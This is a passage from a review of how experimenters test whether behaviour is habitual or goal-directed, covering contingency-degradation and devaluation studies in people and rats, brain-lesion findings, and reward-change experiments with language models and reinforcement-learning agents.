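In Experiment 1, training blocks and reversed blocks alternated on the third day, which may have kept people alert. Molinero and colleagues therefore also compared people by the cue in their first test block that day. The 23 people who started with the overtrained cue adjusted somewhat less than the 27 who started with the standard cue (d = 0.46). The difference was not significant, and a Bayes factor of 1.4 in favor of an effect is almost no evidence.

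Experiment 2 removed the filler cue, so nobody encountered a reversed contingency before the third day. The same comparison gave a difference in the opposite direction (d = −0.40), with a Bayes factor of 8.3 in favor of no effect. Experiment 3 repeated the design of Experiment 1 with enough people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the earlier trend if it was real. The difference almost disappeared (d = 0.05), with a Bayes factor of 4.5 in favor of no effect, so the trend in Experiment 1 was probably noise.

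These results are good evidence against a large effect of overtraining in this task, but they don't rule out a small one. In Experiment 3, which had the most participants, a rough 95 percent interval around the d_z of 0.11 runs from −0.05 to 0.27. The Bayes factor for that comparison was also the weakest of the three.

Earlier experience of a reversal may have mattered more than the amount of practice. In Experiments 1 and 3, people had met a reversed contingency with the filler cue on the first day, and in the third-day test they pressed in 36 to 40 percent of the seconds. People in Experiment 2 had the same amount of training but no earlier reversal, and they pressed in more than 60 percent. Participants in Experiment 3 pressed at about that rate in their first reversal, with the filler cue. Molinero and colleagues did not assign people to these conditions at random, so the comparison is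 only suggestive.

People also differed widely from one another. In Experiment 1, the test press rate for the overtrained cue had a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The largest standard deviation possible with that mean is about 0.49, so many people must have pressed either in nearly every second or in very few. Someone who pressed in every second could not have found out about the free coins, and those who kept pressing tended to believe that pressing still brought coins, so their persistence is poor evidence of habit.

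#### A four-day version

Nebe and colleagues trained about half of their 220 participants on a version of the space-bar task for four consecutive days. The task mixed blocks that had a strong or moderate positive contingency with blocks in which free money weakened it. The participants adjusted their pressing to the contingency, as the healthy volunteers in the original study had. According to Molinero and colleagues, the participants were no less sensitive to the contingency at the end of training than on the first day.

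Nebe and colleagues also found that the contingency test and five other laboratory measures of habit did not identify the same people as habitual. Among measures based on choices, no correlation between two tasks was stronger than −0.09, and among measures based on response times the strongest was 0.20. No task measure had a correlation of 0.3 or more with questionnaires about everyday habits. The researchers did not know how similar a person's scores would be if they repeated each task, and unreliable tasks would also produce weak correlations. In either case, a person's score on one of these tests is weak evidence of their habits in general.

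### The same difficulty with devaluation

Experimenters have had similar trouble with outcome devaluation. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one snack until they no longer wanted it. People who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than people who had trained for only one. Activity in the posterior putamen, a brain region associated with habits, also rose with practice. But the groups had only 16 and 15 people.

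De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to show that overtraining creates habits in people. In one, 74 students pressed a foot pedal to avoid a mild electric shock to the left or right wrist. Some had two training trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist while the participant watched, so pressing the pedal for that side no longer had a purpose. Another experiment replaced the shocks with a loud noise, and a third used a task in which participants are told that some outcomes have lost their value. The remaining two repeated the experiment by Tricomi and colleagues. Across the five experiments, each group had at least 24 people.

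Pool and colleagues ran the snack experiment in several laboratories and found no significant difference in sensitivity to devaluation between people trained for two sessions on one day and people trained for twelve sessions over three days. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that the sample looked goal-directed on average, but only about a third of participants clearly preferred to work for the snack they still wanted, while about two thirds responded almost equally for both snacks. People who reported more worry and discontent became insensitive to devaluation sooner.

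The snack task and the coin task gave nearly opposite results in people, and training had little effect in either. In Nebe and colleagues' version of the snack task, after only two sessions, participants said they liked a snack less once they had eaten their fill, but they pressed for it as much as before. In the coin task, most people adjusted even after 24 blocks of practice. The schedules may explain part of this difference. The snack task used an interval schedule, while the coin task gave every second with a press the same chance of a reward, much like a ratio schedule. Rats also become insensitive more easily on interval schedules than on ratio schedules. But the tasks differ in many other ways, including the reward and the kind of test.

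These null results also affect how to interpret the OCD findings. If practice does not make healthy people less sensitive to these tests, a patient's insensitivity is weak evidence of an overactive habit system. De Wit and colleagues think compulsive people perform poorly on devaluation tests because their goal-directed control is weak. Molinero and colleagues warn against circular reasoning, in which researchers assume that patients have stronger habits, find that a test separates them from healthy people, and conclude that the test measures habit.

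### Why people adjust so easily

One proposed explanation is that experimenters have changed the contingency too often. Habits seem to need stable conditions, and participants who face a new contingency every two minutes have reason to keep checking what their presses do. This may apply to the experiments by Vaghi and colleagues and by Nebe and colleagues, but it does not explain Experiment 2 by Molinero and colleagues, in which the contingency stayed constant until the first test on the third day and overtraining still had no effect.

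Another explanation is that a contingency test with a single key only requires a person to stop pressing. Du and Haith argued in 2025 that people can easily control whether they respond at all, and that this decision may become habitual only after a very large amount of practice, if ever. Molinero and colleagues think this may be why they found no habits in their test.

But a rat also only has to stop pressing its lever, and long training makes that harder for rats, so this can't fully explain the difference between the species. Instructions, which rats can't be given, may also help people. Molinero and colleagues told their participants that coins could arrive without a response, because earlier research had found that people judge contingencies better when they know that not responding is an option.

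#### Habits under time pressure

People may also form habits in these experiments but have enough time to override them. In 2019, Hardwick and colleagues trained people extensively to give particular responses to particular stimuli, then changed some of the pairings. People mistakenly gave the old response more often when they had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but not when they had longer. The old response was apparently ready before the correct one.

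Luque and colleagues found a similar effect in a devaluation task, which Nebe and colleagues describe. Participants gave cookies to one of two aliens in exchange for diamonds worth different numbers of points. In the test, the experimenters announced that one kind of diamond had become worthless, so participants sometimes had to switch to the other alien. After three days of training, people still chose correctly. But when they had at most half a second to respond, switching slowed them down more for the overtrained responses. With four seconds, this effect disappeared. Nebe and colleagues also found that people responded more slowly on switch trials in a four-day version of the task.

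The coin task has no such deadline. A participant who notices that pressing has become counterproductive can decide once to leave the key alone for the rest of the block. A habit might still cause a few presses before that decision, but the press rate is averaged over 120 seconds, so five extra seconds of pressing would raise it by only 0.04. That is small compared with the differences between participants. Molinero and colleagues suggest adding deadlines or bonuses for fast responses to future contingency tests.

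However, time pressure may not reveal the same kind of habit in people that experimenters see in rats. An overtrained rat keeps pressing even when it has several minutes to stop, while the human effects last a fraction of a second. The evidence from people is also mixed. Rafei and colleagues reported in 2025 that devaluation and remapping tasks gave different results under time pressure.

#### More practice, in more ordinary places

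Three days of training may be too short to form a habit. Molinero and colleagues doubt this, because their participants' press rates leveled off after about three blocks and because Hardwick's group found little increase in habits when training was extended from days to weeks. The leveling off is weak evidence, since overtraining by definition continues after performance stops improving. Molinero and colleagues also acknowledge that people vary a lot in how much practice they need to form a habit.

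Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2024), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, argue that the laboratory is part of the problem because it is unlike the places where people form their habits. Experimenters also usually pack the practice into a few long sessions, whereas everyday habits develop over weeks or months. Some researchers now train people through a phone app instead. Molinero and colleagues consider this promising but want more evidence that the procedures measure habit reliably.

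Stress might also bring out habits by weakening deliberate control. A 2024 preprint by Alfei Palloni and colleagues reported that acute stress made people more habitual in a contingency degradation task. However, most experiments on stress and habits use a single session, and a stressed person may make mistakes without having formed any habit. Molinero and colleagues recommend including a condition with minimal training, in which people can make such mistakes but have had no time to form habits.

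## What a persisting response does and does not show

A stressed volunteer who keeps pressing after the contingency changes may have a habit or may be making a mistake, and the press rate doesn't distinguish the two. Goal-directed responding drops when the action no longer affects the outcome. These tests have no direct measure of habit, so experimenters infer it when responding fails to drop. Watson and colleagues object to the assumption that anything not goal-directed must be habitual. A subject may also be confused, may never have learned what its action caused, or may be exploring because it has noticed a change.

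An experiment can also miss a real drop in pressing by chance. Suppose free pellets reduce pressing by 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists count as a large effect. An experiment that gives free pellets to ten rats and none to ten others has only about a 40 percent chance of finding a significant difference. The other 60 percent of the time, researchers who took the null result as evidence of habit would be wrong. Watson and colleagues note that animal studies are often underpowered.

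A partial drop in responding is also hard to interpret. According to Watson and colleagues, an animal may switch quickly between habitual and goal-directed presses during a test, so its total may include both kinds. They cite an experiment in which mice pressed a lever for the same pellet in a goal-directed way in one setting and out of habit in another.

### How a goal-directed subject can go on responding

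The simplest reason for continued responding is that the subject has not noticed the change. Rats often have a 5 percent chance of a free pellet in each second without a press, so evidence of the change comes slowly. A rat would have to leave the lever alone for 59 seconds to have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one free pellet. A volunteer who gets free payments in 60 percent of the one-second slots would need about four seconds for the same chance of a free payment.

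In people, causal ratings like those Molinero's group collected can reveal an outdated belief. Someone who rates the effect of pressing at 50 out of 100 after ΔP has fallen to zero has such a belief, and acting on it is still goal-directed. *Reduced Glutamate Turnover in the Putamen Is Linked With Automatic Habits* describes people with cocaine addiction who had trouble detecting changes in what their actions caused and were unaware of those changes. Their persistence is therefore poor evidence of habit, despite the paper's title. Balleine reports that the causal judgments of young people with major depression also responded relatively little when the real causal relationship changed.

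But a rating doesn't establish what drives the behavior. *Reduced Glutamate Turnover* also cites earlier research in which damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, made people less aware of what their actions caused. The damage wasn't enough on its own to stop them adjusting when a contingency broke down. Many patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, by contrast, kept pressing although they knew it made no difference. An accurate rating therefore rules out ignorance as the reason for persisting, while an inaccurate one shows only that ignorance is a possible reason.

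#### Subjects that never stop to find out

An attentive subject may not learn that the contingency has changed if it never stops responding. After the reversal in Molinero's task, each slot without a press had a 0.9 chance of a payment, but a volunteer who pressed in every slot would have earned the same as before. Skipping one slot would probably have brought a payment, but the volunteer could easily have attributed it to a late press.

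The experimenter could fix this by forcing pauses, for example by locking the key for 12 random seconds in every block. The volunteer would then receive about 11 free payments after the change and none before it. If the volunteer still presses whenever the key works, lack of information is no longer a good explanation.

The key should stay visible while it is locked, because a subject that gets coins only when the key is gone may conclude that coins come in the absence of the key. The pauses should also occur during training. Otherwise the subject has no earlier pauses to compare with those in the test, and an unfamiliar interruption might by itself restore goal-directed control, as surprising food did in Bouton's rats.

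#### Contingencies that still favor responding

Persistence is also sensible when responding still pays, as it did for Vaghi's patients in the block with a ΔP of 0.3. Each press there added 0.3 of a payment on average. At the two groups' press rates, the healthy volunteers could expect about 50 payments and the patients, who appeared less sensitive to the contingency, about 55. A person who cared only about money should have pressed in every slot, which would have earned about 72 payments on average.

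Reducing ΔP to zero removes the advantage of responding. But if responding has no downside, a goal-directed person also has no reason to stop, so continued pressing may reflect boredom or caution.

A response cost makes persistence meaningful. If a payment is worth 10 points and a press costs 1 point, pressing is worthwhile only when 10 × ΔP is greater than 1, which means ΔP must be above 0.1. At zero contingency, with a 0.6 chance of a payment either way, somebody who presses in every slot of a 120-slot block ends with about 600 points, compared with about 720 for somebody who never presses.

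The point deduction for pressing needs to be there from the start of training, because a new deduction is a punishment. Balleine writes that rats pressing from habit quickly return to goal-directed control when a press brings something noxious. A deduction that appears only in the test could therefore break the habit that the experimenter wants to measure. A negative ΔP avoids this problem because pressing reduces earnings without adding a new event after each press. At a ΔP of −0.3, each press loses 3 points on average, or 360 points over a block.

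#### Changes that look temporary

A subject with long experience has good grounds for doubting a sudden change. Suppose it estimates the chance of a free payment by averaging over every second in which it has ever waited. If it waited for N seconds in training without a payment, and then waits for n seconds with a 0.6 chance of one, its average estimate will be

0.6n / (N + n)

This reaches 0.3, half the true value, when n equals N. A briefly trained subject that has already spent 100 seconds waiting reaches that point after 100 more, while an overtrained subject that has spent 2,000 seconds needs another 2,000. The overtrained subject adjusts twenty times more slowly, even though it has no habit. A single ten-minute test of both subjects would show what looks like a classic overtraining effect.

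People may also keep responding because they expect a change to be temporary. *The evaluation of devaluation*, a critique of how experimenters devalue rewards in people, describes an experiment by Hogarth and Chase in which smokers smoked until they no longer wanted a cigarette, but kept responding at high rates to cues linked to tobacco. The paper argues that this behavior was goal-directed, because the smokers knew their satisfaction wouldn't last and were collecting cigarettes for later. Similarly, a person who expects a broken machine to start working again may keep pushing its button.

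The experimenter can run the new contingency for many sessions and compare how long subjects with different amounts of training take to adjust. A subject that kept responding only because it doubted the change should adjust with enough sessions.

### Habits that yield to feedback

Longer exposure makes the test harder to interpret, because habits also change eventually. A subject can stop a useless action without knowing what the action causes, if it gets enough feedback about each thing it does.

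Consider a learner that stores one number for each action and moves that number a tenth of the way toward whatever reward follows. After training with a 0.6 chance of a payment for pressing and none for waiting, the stored values are 0.6 and 0. The experimenter then raises the chance for waiting to 0.9. Pressing keeps its value of 0.6, while after k waits the value of waiting is on average

0.9 × (1 − 0.9^k)

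This passes 0.6 at the eleventh wait. If the learner waits in one second out of ten to explore, it will switch to waiting after about 110 seconds, within a single two-minute block. It will do so without having stored anything about coins or causes.

A planning system would not do better in this task. It could estimate the probability of a payment for each action, also moving a tenth of the way toward each new outcome, and multiply that probability by the current worth of a coin. As long as the coin keeps its worth, the product equals the value that the other learner stores. The two systems therefore make the same choices from the same experience, and the learning curve cannot distinguish them. Their choices differ when the coin loses its worth, as in a devaluation test, or when the experimenter announces the change. Once told that coins now arrive whatever it does, a planner can adjust before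 experiencing the change, whereas a learner that only stores values has to wait for feedback.

Procedures that stop rewarding the response, such as the matched-rate version, weaken this kind of habit even when there is no better option. The same learner's value for pressing falls from 0.6 to about 0.06 after 22 unrewarded presses.

Sensitivity that appears late in a test with continuing outcomes is weak evidence of planning. In *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, the experimenters degraded the link between one of two actions and its outcome over several sessions. Some rats received a drug that silenced a pathway between the thalamus and the cortex. While the outcomes kept arriving, these rats reduced the degraded action as much as untreated rats did. The groups differed only in a later choice test without outcomes,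 where the untreated rats still favored the intact action and the treated rats did not.

Devaluation tests withhold outcomes to exclude feedback, but their results depend on which part of the test the experimenter scores. Watson and colleagues point out that the difference between a valued and a devalued action is usually largest in the first minutes. This difference shrinks as both responses fade, so a longer scoring window is more likely to suggest a habit. Some rats have also shown goal-directed responding that returned later in the test. Minute-by-minute curves would let readers check for these changes, but researchers don't always publish them.

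### When devaluation and degradation disagree

A subject can fail one test and pass the other, so the two tests do not measure a single property. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making*, a review of the brain research, gathers such cases. The table combines its findings with those of the experiments described below. "Impaired" means that animals no longer adjusted to the change.

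| What experimenters did to the brain | Adjusting to devaluation | Adjusting to degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged or silenced the posterior dorsomedial striatum | Impaired | Impaired |
| Damaged the dorsal hippocampus with electric current | Normal | Impaired |
| Damaged the entorhinal cortex | Normal | Impaired |
| Damaged the insular cortex | Impaired | Normal |
| Removed dopamine from the prelimbic cortex, devaluation by illness | Normal | Impaired |
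| Removed dopamine from the prelimbic cortex, devaluation by satiety | Impaired | Impaired |

#### The striatum, where the tests agree

The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain. In *The role of the dorsomedial striatum in instrumental conditioning*, Yin, Ostlund and colleagues (2005) trained rats to press two levers for two different outcomes. Damage to the posterior dorsomedial part before training made the rats insensitive to both tests, while damage to the anterior part had no effect. Posterior damage after training had the same effect as damage before it, so rats need the region both to learn what an action causes and to use that knowledge.

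In the last experiment, muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural activity, temporarily silenced the posterior region. The rats again ignored both changes, although they could still tell the two levers apart and the two foods apart. That control is important because rats that confused the levers would also have seemed insensitive to the changes.

The neighboring dorsolateral striatum has the opposite role. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) found that rats with damage there stayed sensitive to devaluation after training on interval schedules, which usually produce habits.

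In *Inactivation of dorsolateral striatum enhances sensitivity to changes in the action–outcome contingency*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2006) trained rats for ten days to press a lever for sucrose on interval schedules. They then ran one session in which the contingency was reversed for some of the rats, so that each press delayed the sucrose. Each of these rats had a *yoked* partner, which received sucrose at the same moments whatever it did, so any extra decline in pressing in the first group had to come from the reversed contingency. Before the session, the researchers gave half the rats in each group muscimol in the dorsolateral striatum and the other half an inactive fluid.

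The next day, all the rats took a test without sucrose or drug. Rats that had received the inactive fluid pressed as much as their yoked partners, as if they had not learned the new rule. Rats that had received muscimol pressed less than their partners. One session was therefore enough for a rat to learn the rule when the region associated with habits was inactivated. If the drug also slowed pressing during that session, part of the muscimol rats' advantage would come from having more pauses in which to learn that waiting brought sucrose. But the drug had worn off by the test, so it can't have reduced pressing directly that day.

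#### The hippocampus, where they come apart

Corbit and Balleine (2000), in *The Role of the Hippocampus in Instrumental Conditioning*, used electric current to damage rats' dorsal hippocampus, a region important for memory of places and events. They trained these rats, and others given a sham operation, to press two levers for different foods while hungry. The damaged rats pressed less for a food after it was devalued, so they knew which lever produced which food and acted on that knowledge. But when free food broke the link between one lever and its food, they did not reduce their pressing of that lever more than the other.

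Those rats persisted, but they were not habitual by the other test. Corbit, Ostlund and Balleine (2002), in *Sensitivity to Instrumental Contingency Degradation Is Mediated by the Entorhinal Cortex*, repeated the experiment and added lesions made with a toxin that kills cells but largely spares the fibers passing through. They traced the deficit to the entorhinal cortex, a neighboring region, and its outputs through the dorsal hippocampus.

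These animals may have failed because they could not learn that the box itself predicts free food. Halbout and colleagues think normal rats press less because they learn this association, and without it pressing would still seem useful. *A hippocampo-cortical pathway detects changes in the validity of an action* supports this account with separate tests of learning about places. Temporarily inhibiting the ventral hippocampus made rats less sensitive to degradation, and the paper links this deficit to a failure to learn that the context predicted food. Inhibiting the dorsal hippocampus did not reduce sensitivity. That result conflicts with the idea that dorsal cells are responsible for this sensitivity, but not with an effect of damage to fibers passing through the region. In both the earlier animals and the rats with ventral inhibition, a failure to learn about the surroundings could easily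 be mistaken for habit.

#### The prelimbic cortex

Corbit and Balleine (2003), in *The role of prelimbic cortex in instrumental conditioning*, found that damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the rat's brain, impaired goal-directed choice only when no food was available in the test. In that test, normal rats that had eaten their fill of one food pressed less on the lever for that food, while rats with prelimbic damage pressed less on both levers. When the experimenters presented the food itself, or a cue that had accompanied it in training, the damaged rats chose correctly. The prelimbic cortex is often described as necessary for goal-directed action, but these results suggest a narrower role. Corbit and Balleine think the rats had learned what each lever did but couldn't hold it in working memory long enough to choose. They also suggest that the rats might have relied on links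 from foods to actions instead of from actions to foods.

Rats with prelimbic damage have responded to contingency degradation in different ways. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition* reports that in a 1998 experiment, such rats cut back on both actions when the experimenters degraded the contingency for one. In the experiments by Corbit and Balleine, they pressed the degraded lever more while free food was arriving, then reduced both actions equally in extinction. Both patterns count as insensitivity to degradation, even though the rats did not simply keep responding as before.

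Devaluation and degradation tests also gave different results in *A role for medial prefrontal dopaminergic innervation in instrumental conditioning*, in which Naneix, Marchand and colleagues destroyed the dopamine fibers in rats' prelimbic cortex before training. The rats learned to press at a normal rate and passed a devaluation test but failed a degradation test. The same group later found the same test results in healthy adolescent rats, and attributed them to a dopamine system that had not finished developing.

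However, Lex and Hauber reported in 2010 that similar lesions impaired both. To devalue the food, Naneix's group had paired it with illness, whereas Lex and Hauber had fed the rats until they were full. According to *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition*, the two methods may depend on different processes, with prelimbic dopamine needed for tracking hunger but not for using memories of illness. So whether these rats count as goal-directed depends partly on how the experimenters devalued the food.

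Contingency tests can also give conflicting results. Coutureau and colleagues found in 2012 that damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, including the prelimbic region, made rats insensitive when the contingency fell to zero but not when it reversed. Such rats would look habitual in Halbout's procedure and goal-directed in Manusky's.

Studies of marmosets show that difference scores can also mislead. *Role of the Perigenual Anterior Cingulate and Orbitofrontal Cortex in Contingency Learning* reports that monkeys with damage to either of two prefrontal regions responded equally whether or not free juice had broken the link between response and reward. In another study, Duan and colleagues temporarily silenced area 11, the front part of the orbitofrontal cortex, and the gap between intact and degraded sessions grew. It grew because the monkeys responded more in the intact sessions, while their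 responding in the degraded ones fell no further. Judged by the difference score alone, they would have seemed to understand degradation better.

### Whether one test can stand in for the other

Most experimenters run only one of the two tests and then describe the behavior as goal-directed or habitual. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition* argues against this practice. To pass a devaluation test, an animal has to register that the food has changed in value, remember which action earned it and combine the two facts when no food is present. A degradation test requires it to notice free food, keep track of its own recent actions and work out which of them affected food delivery. A brain injury or a drug can disrupt any of these steps, and a single test can't show which one failed.

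In a 1998 experiment by Dickinson, Squire, Varga and Smith, devaluing the food did not change how sensitive rats were to a reversed contingency, in which they get food by not pressing. A rat that doesn't want the food has no reason to hold back for it, so some of the restraint probably doesn't come from pursuing the food. If so, passing this test shows that the animal has learned about the contingency, but not that it acts for the sake of the outcome.

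However, most of the disagreements between contingency degradation and outcome devaluation tests come from animals with brain damage. In healthy animals, long practice tends to affect both tests. Manusky's overtrained mice failed both. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats that pressed when a lever slid into the box did not slow down during contingency degradation, whether they worked for pellets or sucrose. When the same rats later developed an aversion to the food, they refused it in the test box too, but they did not press any less. Balleine's view that the goal-directed and habitual systems compete for control explains this agreement, because whichever system wins determines the result of both tests.

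The objection has some force, but it applies only to subjects whose brains are known to be normal and whose training is known to produce habits. Researchers most want an answer for psychiatric patients, animals on drugs and adolescent rats, and a single test is least reliable for these subjects. If a subject fails only a degradation test, the safe conclusion is that it did not adjust to that change in contingency. If it fails both tests after passing them earlier in training, habit is much more likely, but an animal that has lost interest in everything could also fail both.

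### A positive test for habit

A habit is supposed to link a particular situation to a particular response, so an experimenter could test for that link directly. Turner and Balleine (2023) argue in *Stimulus control of habits* that researchers have established tests to confirm goal-directed control but no comparable test to confirm a habit. They trained rats with two cues, each signaling which of two responses would earn food. Both responses earned the same food.

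The shared food is the important part of the design. If the cues went with different foods, a cue could remind the rat of one food, and thinking of that food could lead it to the matching response. With a single food, that thought would favor both responses equally, so a rat that still makes the matching response must be using what it has learned about the cue. The shared food also seems to allow habits to form, since rats with two responses for two foods tend to stay goal-directed.

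Turner and Balleine then devalued the food and tested the rats without it. In an invented example, a rat normally makes 30 presses while a cue is on, 27 of them on the matching lever. The table shows the pattern each explanation predicts after devaluation.

| What drives the pressing | Presses on the matching lever | Presses on the other lever |
|---|---|---|
| Habit triggered by the cue | 27 | 3 |
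| Desire for the food | 5 | 1 |
| General excitement or confusion | 15 | 15 |

An ordinary devaluation test compares only the totals, so it can't distinguish the rats in the top row from those in the bottom row. Turner and Balleine's rats matched the top row, since devaluation did not reduce their pressing and their responses remained specific to the cues. When the experimenters made one cue a poorer signal of which response would earn food, they found evidence of goal-directed control again, so the same general arrangement can produce either result.

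A response that matches its cue is not necessarily a habit. A goal-directed rat that knows the left lever works while the tone is on would also press it during the tone, for as long as it wanted the food. The test therefore depends on a devaluation strong enough to remove that desire. *The evaluation of devaluation* shows how often devaluation may fail to do this in people. In one experiment it reviews, the participants classed as insensitive rated the supposedly devalued food as more appealing than the other participants did, so they were probably still working for something they wanted. Turner and Balleine's method narrows the explanations for persistence, but the experimenter must still offer the food to check that the subject refuses it.

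Researchers have proposed other positive signs of habit. A peer reviewer of *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, following Balleine and Dezfouli, lists fast execution, movements that vary little and the grouping of several movements into one unit, alongside resistance to devaluation. Speed and regularity are easy to record during any contingency test, but a skilled goal-directed subject can also be fast and regular.

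The two-cue design could be combined with contingency degradation, though Turner and Balleine's experiment used devaluation. The experimenter would impose a small penalty on every press from the start of training, then add free food during both cues until ΔP is zero under each. A rat that occasionally checks whether the levers still matter would have no reason to prefer the one that matches the cue, because neither makes a difference. A rat with a habit should still press the left lever during one cue and the right lever during the other, despite the penalty and for no gain. The experiment would still need forced pauses, because a rat that believes the old rule would press the same way.

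## Experiments that change what an action earns for artificial agents

Artificial agents are convenient subjects for these tests because an experimenter can copy them exactly, train the copies differently and record everything they do. Researchers have often changed what an agent's actions earn, but few were studying habit, so their experiments only partly resemble contingency degradation.

### Learning in the weights and learning in the context

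A language model can adapt through its *weights* or its *context*. The weights are the numbers inside the network that training sets, and further training changes them. The context is the text the model is currently working from, which for an agent includes a record of its actions and their results. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, so the agent can adapt only by responding to that record.

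Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, separate what an agent learned only in its context from changes to its weights by starting a new conversation with none of the earlier context. The changes to the weights remain, but the rest is lost. If a game stops rewarding option X after 50 rounds, an agent may notice this in its record and switch to Y, yet choose X again at the start of the next conversation.

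Long training changes an agent's weights, so a habit would probably form there. If the experimenter changes the contingency while the weights are fixed, the test shows whether the agent can use its record of recent actions and rewards to override what it learned in training. The experimenter can also let training continue after the change, to measure how quickly the weights adjust. An agent could do well on one test and badly on the other.

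### Two copies, the same rewards

The experiment that comes closest to using free rewards is in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026). Two copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, received the same rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. The other copy was yoked to it, like the rats that received sucrose whenever their partners did.

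Two copies of the model played a two-turn game, answering A or B on each turn. Schulz first trained the model on examples until it answered B, then A. During the next 64 training updates, each covering eight plays, the first copy earned a reward with probability 0.9 after "B, then A" and 0.1 after anything else, a ΔP of 0.8. The yoked copy received the first copy's rewards in the same order whatever it answered, so its ΔP was about zero. For both copies, answering B on the first turn reduced the reward by 0.2.

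Across eight pairs, the copies with control gave the trained answer in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, while the yoked copies gave it in 634. The yoked copies mostly switched to "A, then A", which avoided the cost. They had kept receiving rewards in roughly 89 percent of plays, so a lack of reward can't explain why they gave up the trained answer.

The penalty probably explains most of it. Each update makes an answer more likely if it earned more than the average of the other seven plays, and less likely if it earned less. Suppose every play earns a reward of 1 before the penalty, and a yoked copy answers "B, then A" seven times and "A, then A" once. "A, then A" has the smaller penalty and beats the others by 0.2, while each "B, then A" falls about 0.03 short, so training shifts the copy toward "A, then A". Without a penalty, rewards that ignored the answer would push in no consistent direction, and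 the copy might keep its old answer.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a contingency degradation test. The copies learned the original answer from examples instead of by earning rewards, and the penalty was introduced at the same time as the free rewards. Schulz also gave every copy the same amount of training beforehand, so the experiment can't show whether longer practice would have made the yoked copies more persistent.

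#### What Schulz was measuring

Schulz tested whether control over rewards makes a model learn faster later. After the 64 updates, he kept only each copy's weights and trained the copies on a similar game with new answer symbols. He scored each copy by how far its average performance during this training rose above its starting level. The copies with control scored 4.0 points higher on average than their yoked twins, on a scale where 100 points equals one full reward, and they scored higher in all eight pairs.

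To test whether control had helped the copies that had it or its absence had damaged the yoked copies, Schulz repeated the comparison from eight newly trained starting models. This time there were also reference copies, which received no rewards in the first game and were updated only on a second game that every copy practiced. The copies with control gained 3.8 points more than the reference copies. The yoked copies gained 0.6 points more than the reference copies, a difference that could easily be chance. The advantage therefore came mostly from the benefit of control.

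But the copies with control had also practiced different answers. When Schulz trained other copies on those same answers, without the rewards attached to each play, they gained 3.4 points over the reference copies. Practice alone could therefore explain most of the effect.

A second experiment removed that difference in 16 pairs. Schulz wrote the answers in advance, and both copies trained on them in the same order. In each update, two of the eight plays contained "B, then A" and two plays earned a reward. One copy's rewards always followed "B, then A", a ΔP of 1. The other copy's rewards fell on randomly chosen plays, so every answer had a 0.25 chance of reward and ΔP was zero. Neither copy received a penalty. On a new task with three answers in a row, the copies with dependable rewards gained 8.7 points more than the other copies, and they gained more in all 16 pairs.

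This is strong evidence that contingency during training can affect later learning in this model, though the explanation may be simpler than control. The dependable rewards pushed the copy toward one answer 128 times, while the random ones pushed it in different directions. Schulz leaves open whether any training with a consistent direction would have the same benefit. All 16 pairs came from one starting model. The first experiment's effect appeared again with other starting models and in a version of Qwen3 about three times as large, but Schulz trained only part of each network and used only simple button games.

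None of this measures habit, because a copy that learns a new game quickly might still keep giving its old answer in the old game. The nearest evidence comes from the first experiment, where one of the new games rewarded the reverse of the trained answer. With the eight newly trained starting models, the copies with control gained 0.6 points more than their twins on this reversal, with an interval from −0.5 to 1.8. Rewarded practice did not noticeably slow the reversal, but all the copies had been practicing the reversed answer in the second game throughout.

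### A change in reward at one place

Reinforcement learning researchers had earlier borrowed from animal experiments to test whether agents that plan also adapt as planners should. Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) designed one such test, Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), in *The LoCA Regret*. An agent learns to move around an environment with two goals at opposite ends, T1 with a reward of 4 and T2 with a reward of 2. From most places, the best policy is to go to T1.

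The experimenters then cut the reward at T1 to 1 and confine the agent to a small zone around T1, where it learns that T1 now gives little reward. Finally, they start it midway between the goals and see where it goes. A planner that has learned the new reward should head for T2 at once, although it has not been back to the middle since the change. A learner with only cached values should keep heading for T1, because a local change can leave cached values out of date throughout the environment (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024, *Predictive representations*).

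Suppose a reward loses 3 percent of its value with each step of delay, and the agent stands 10 steps from T1 and 20 from T2. Before the change, T1 is worth 4 × 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 2.95 and T2 is worth 2 × 0.97²⁰ ≈ 1.09. After the change, T1 is worth 0.74.

LoCA tests devaluation, not contingency degradation. The same actions still take the agent to T1, but the reward there is smaller. The agent's time in the restricted zone resembles the stage at which a rat tastes the devalued food away from the lever.

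Van Seijen and colleagues measured how much extra training an agent needs before it reliably goes to T2. This score, called regret, is zero for an ideal planner. On a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, Sarsa(λ), a simple learner that stores values and doesn't plan, scored about 7,300 training steps. MuZero, a planning agent that had set the best results on Atari games, scored 2,240 with its best settings, so it adapted faster but was still far from ideal.

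An agent that plans can still adapt poorly to a change in reward if its predictions assume its old behavior. In a small grid world, van Seijen and colleagues compared agents that predicted one, two or five steps ahead. The two- and five-step predictions assumed that the agent would keep behaving as it had during training. These longer predictions sped up learning on a single task, but regret after the change rose from about 1,700 steps for the one-step agent to 24,900 for the two-step agent and 34,800 for the five-step agent.

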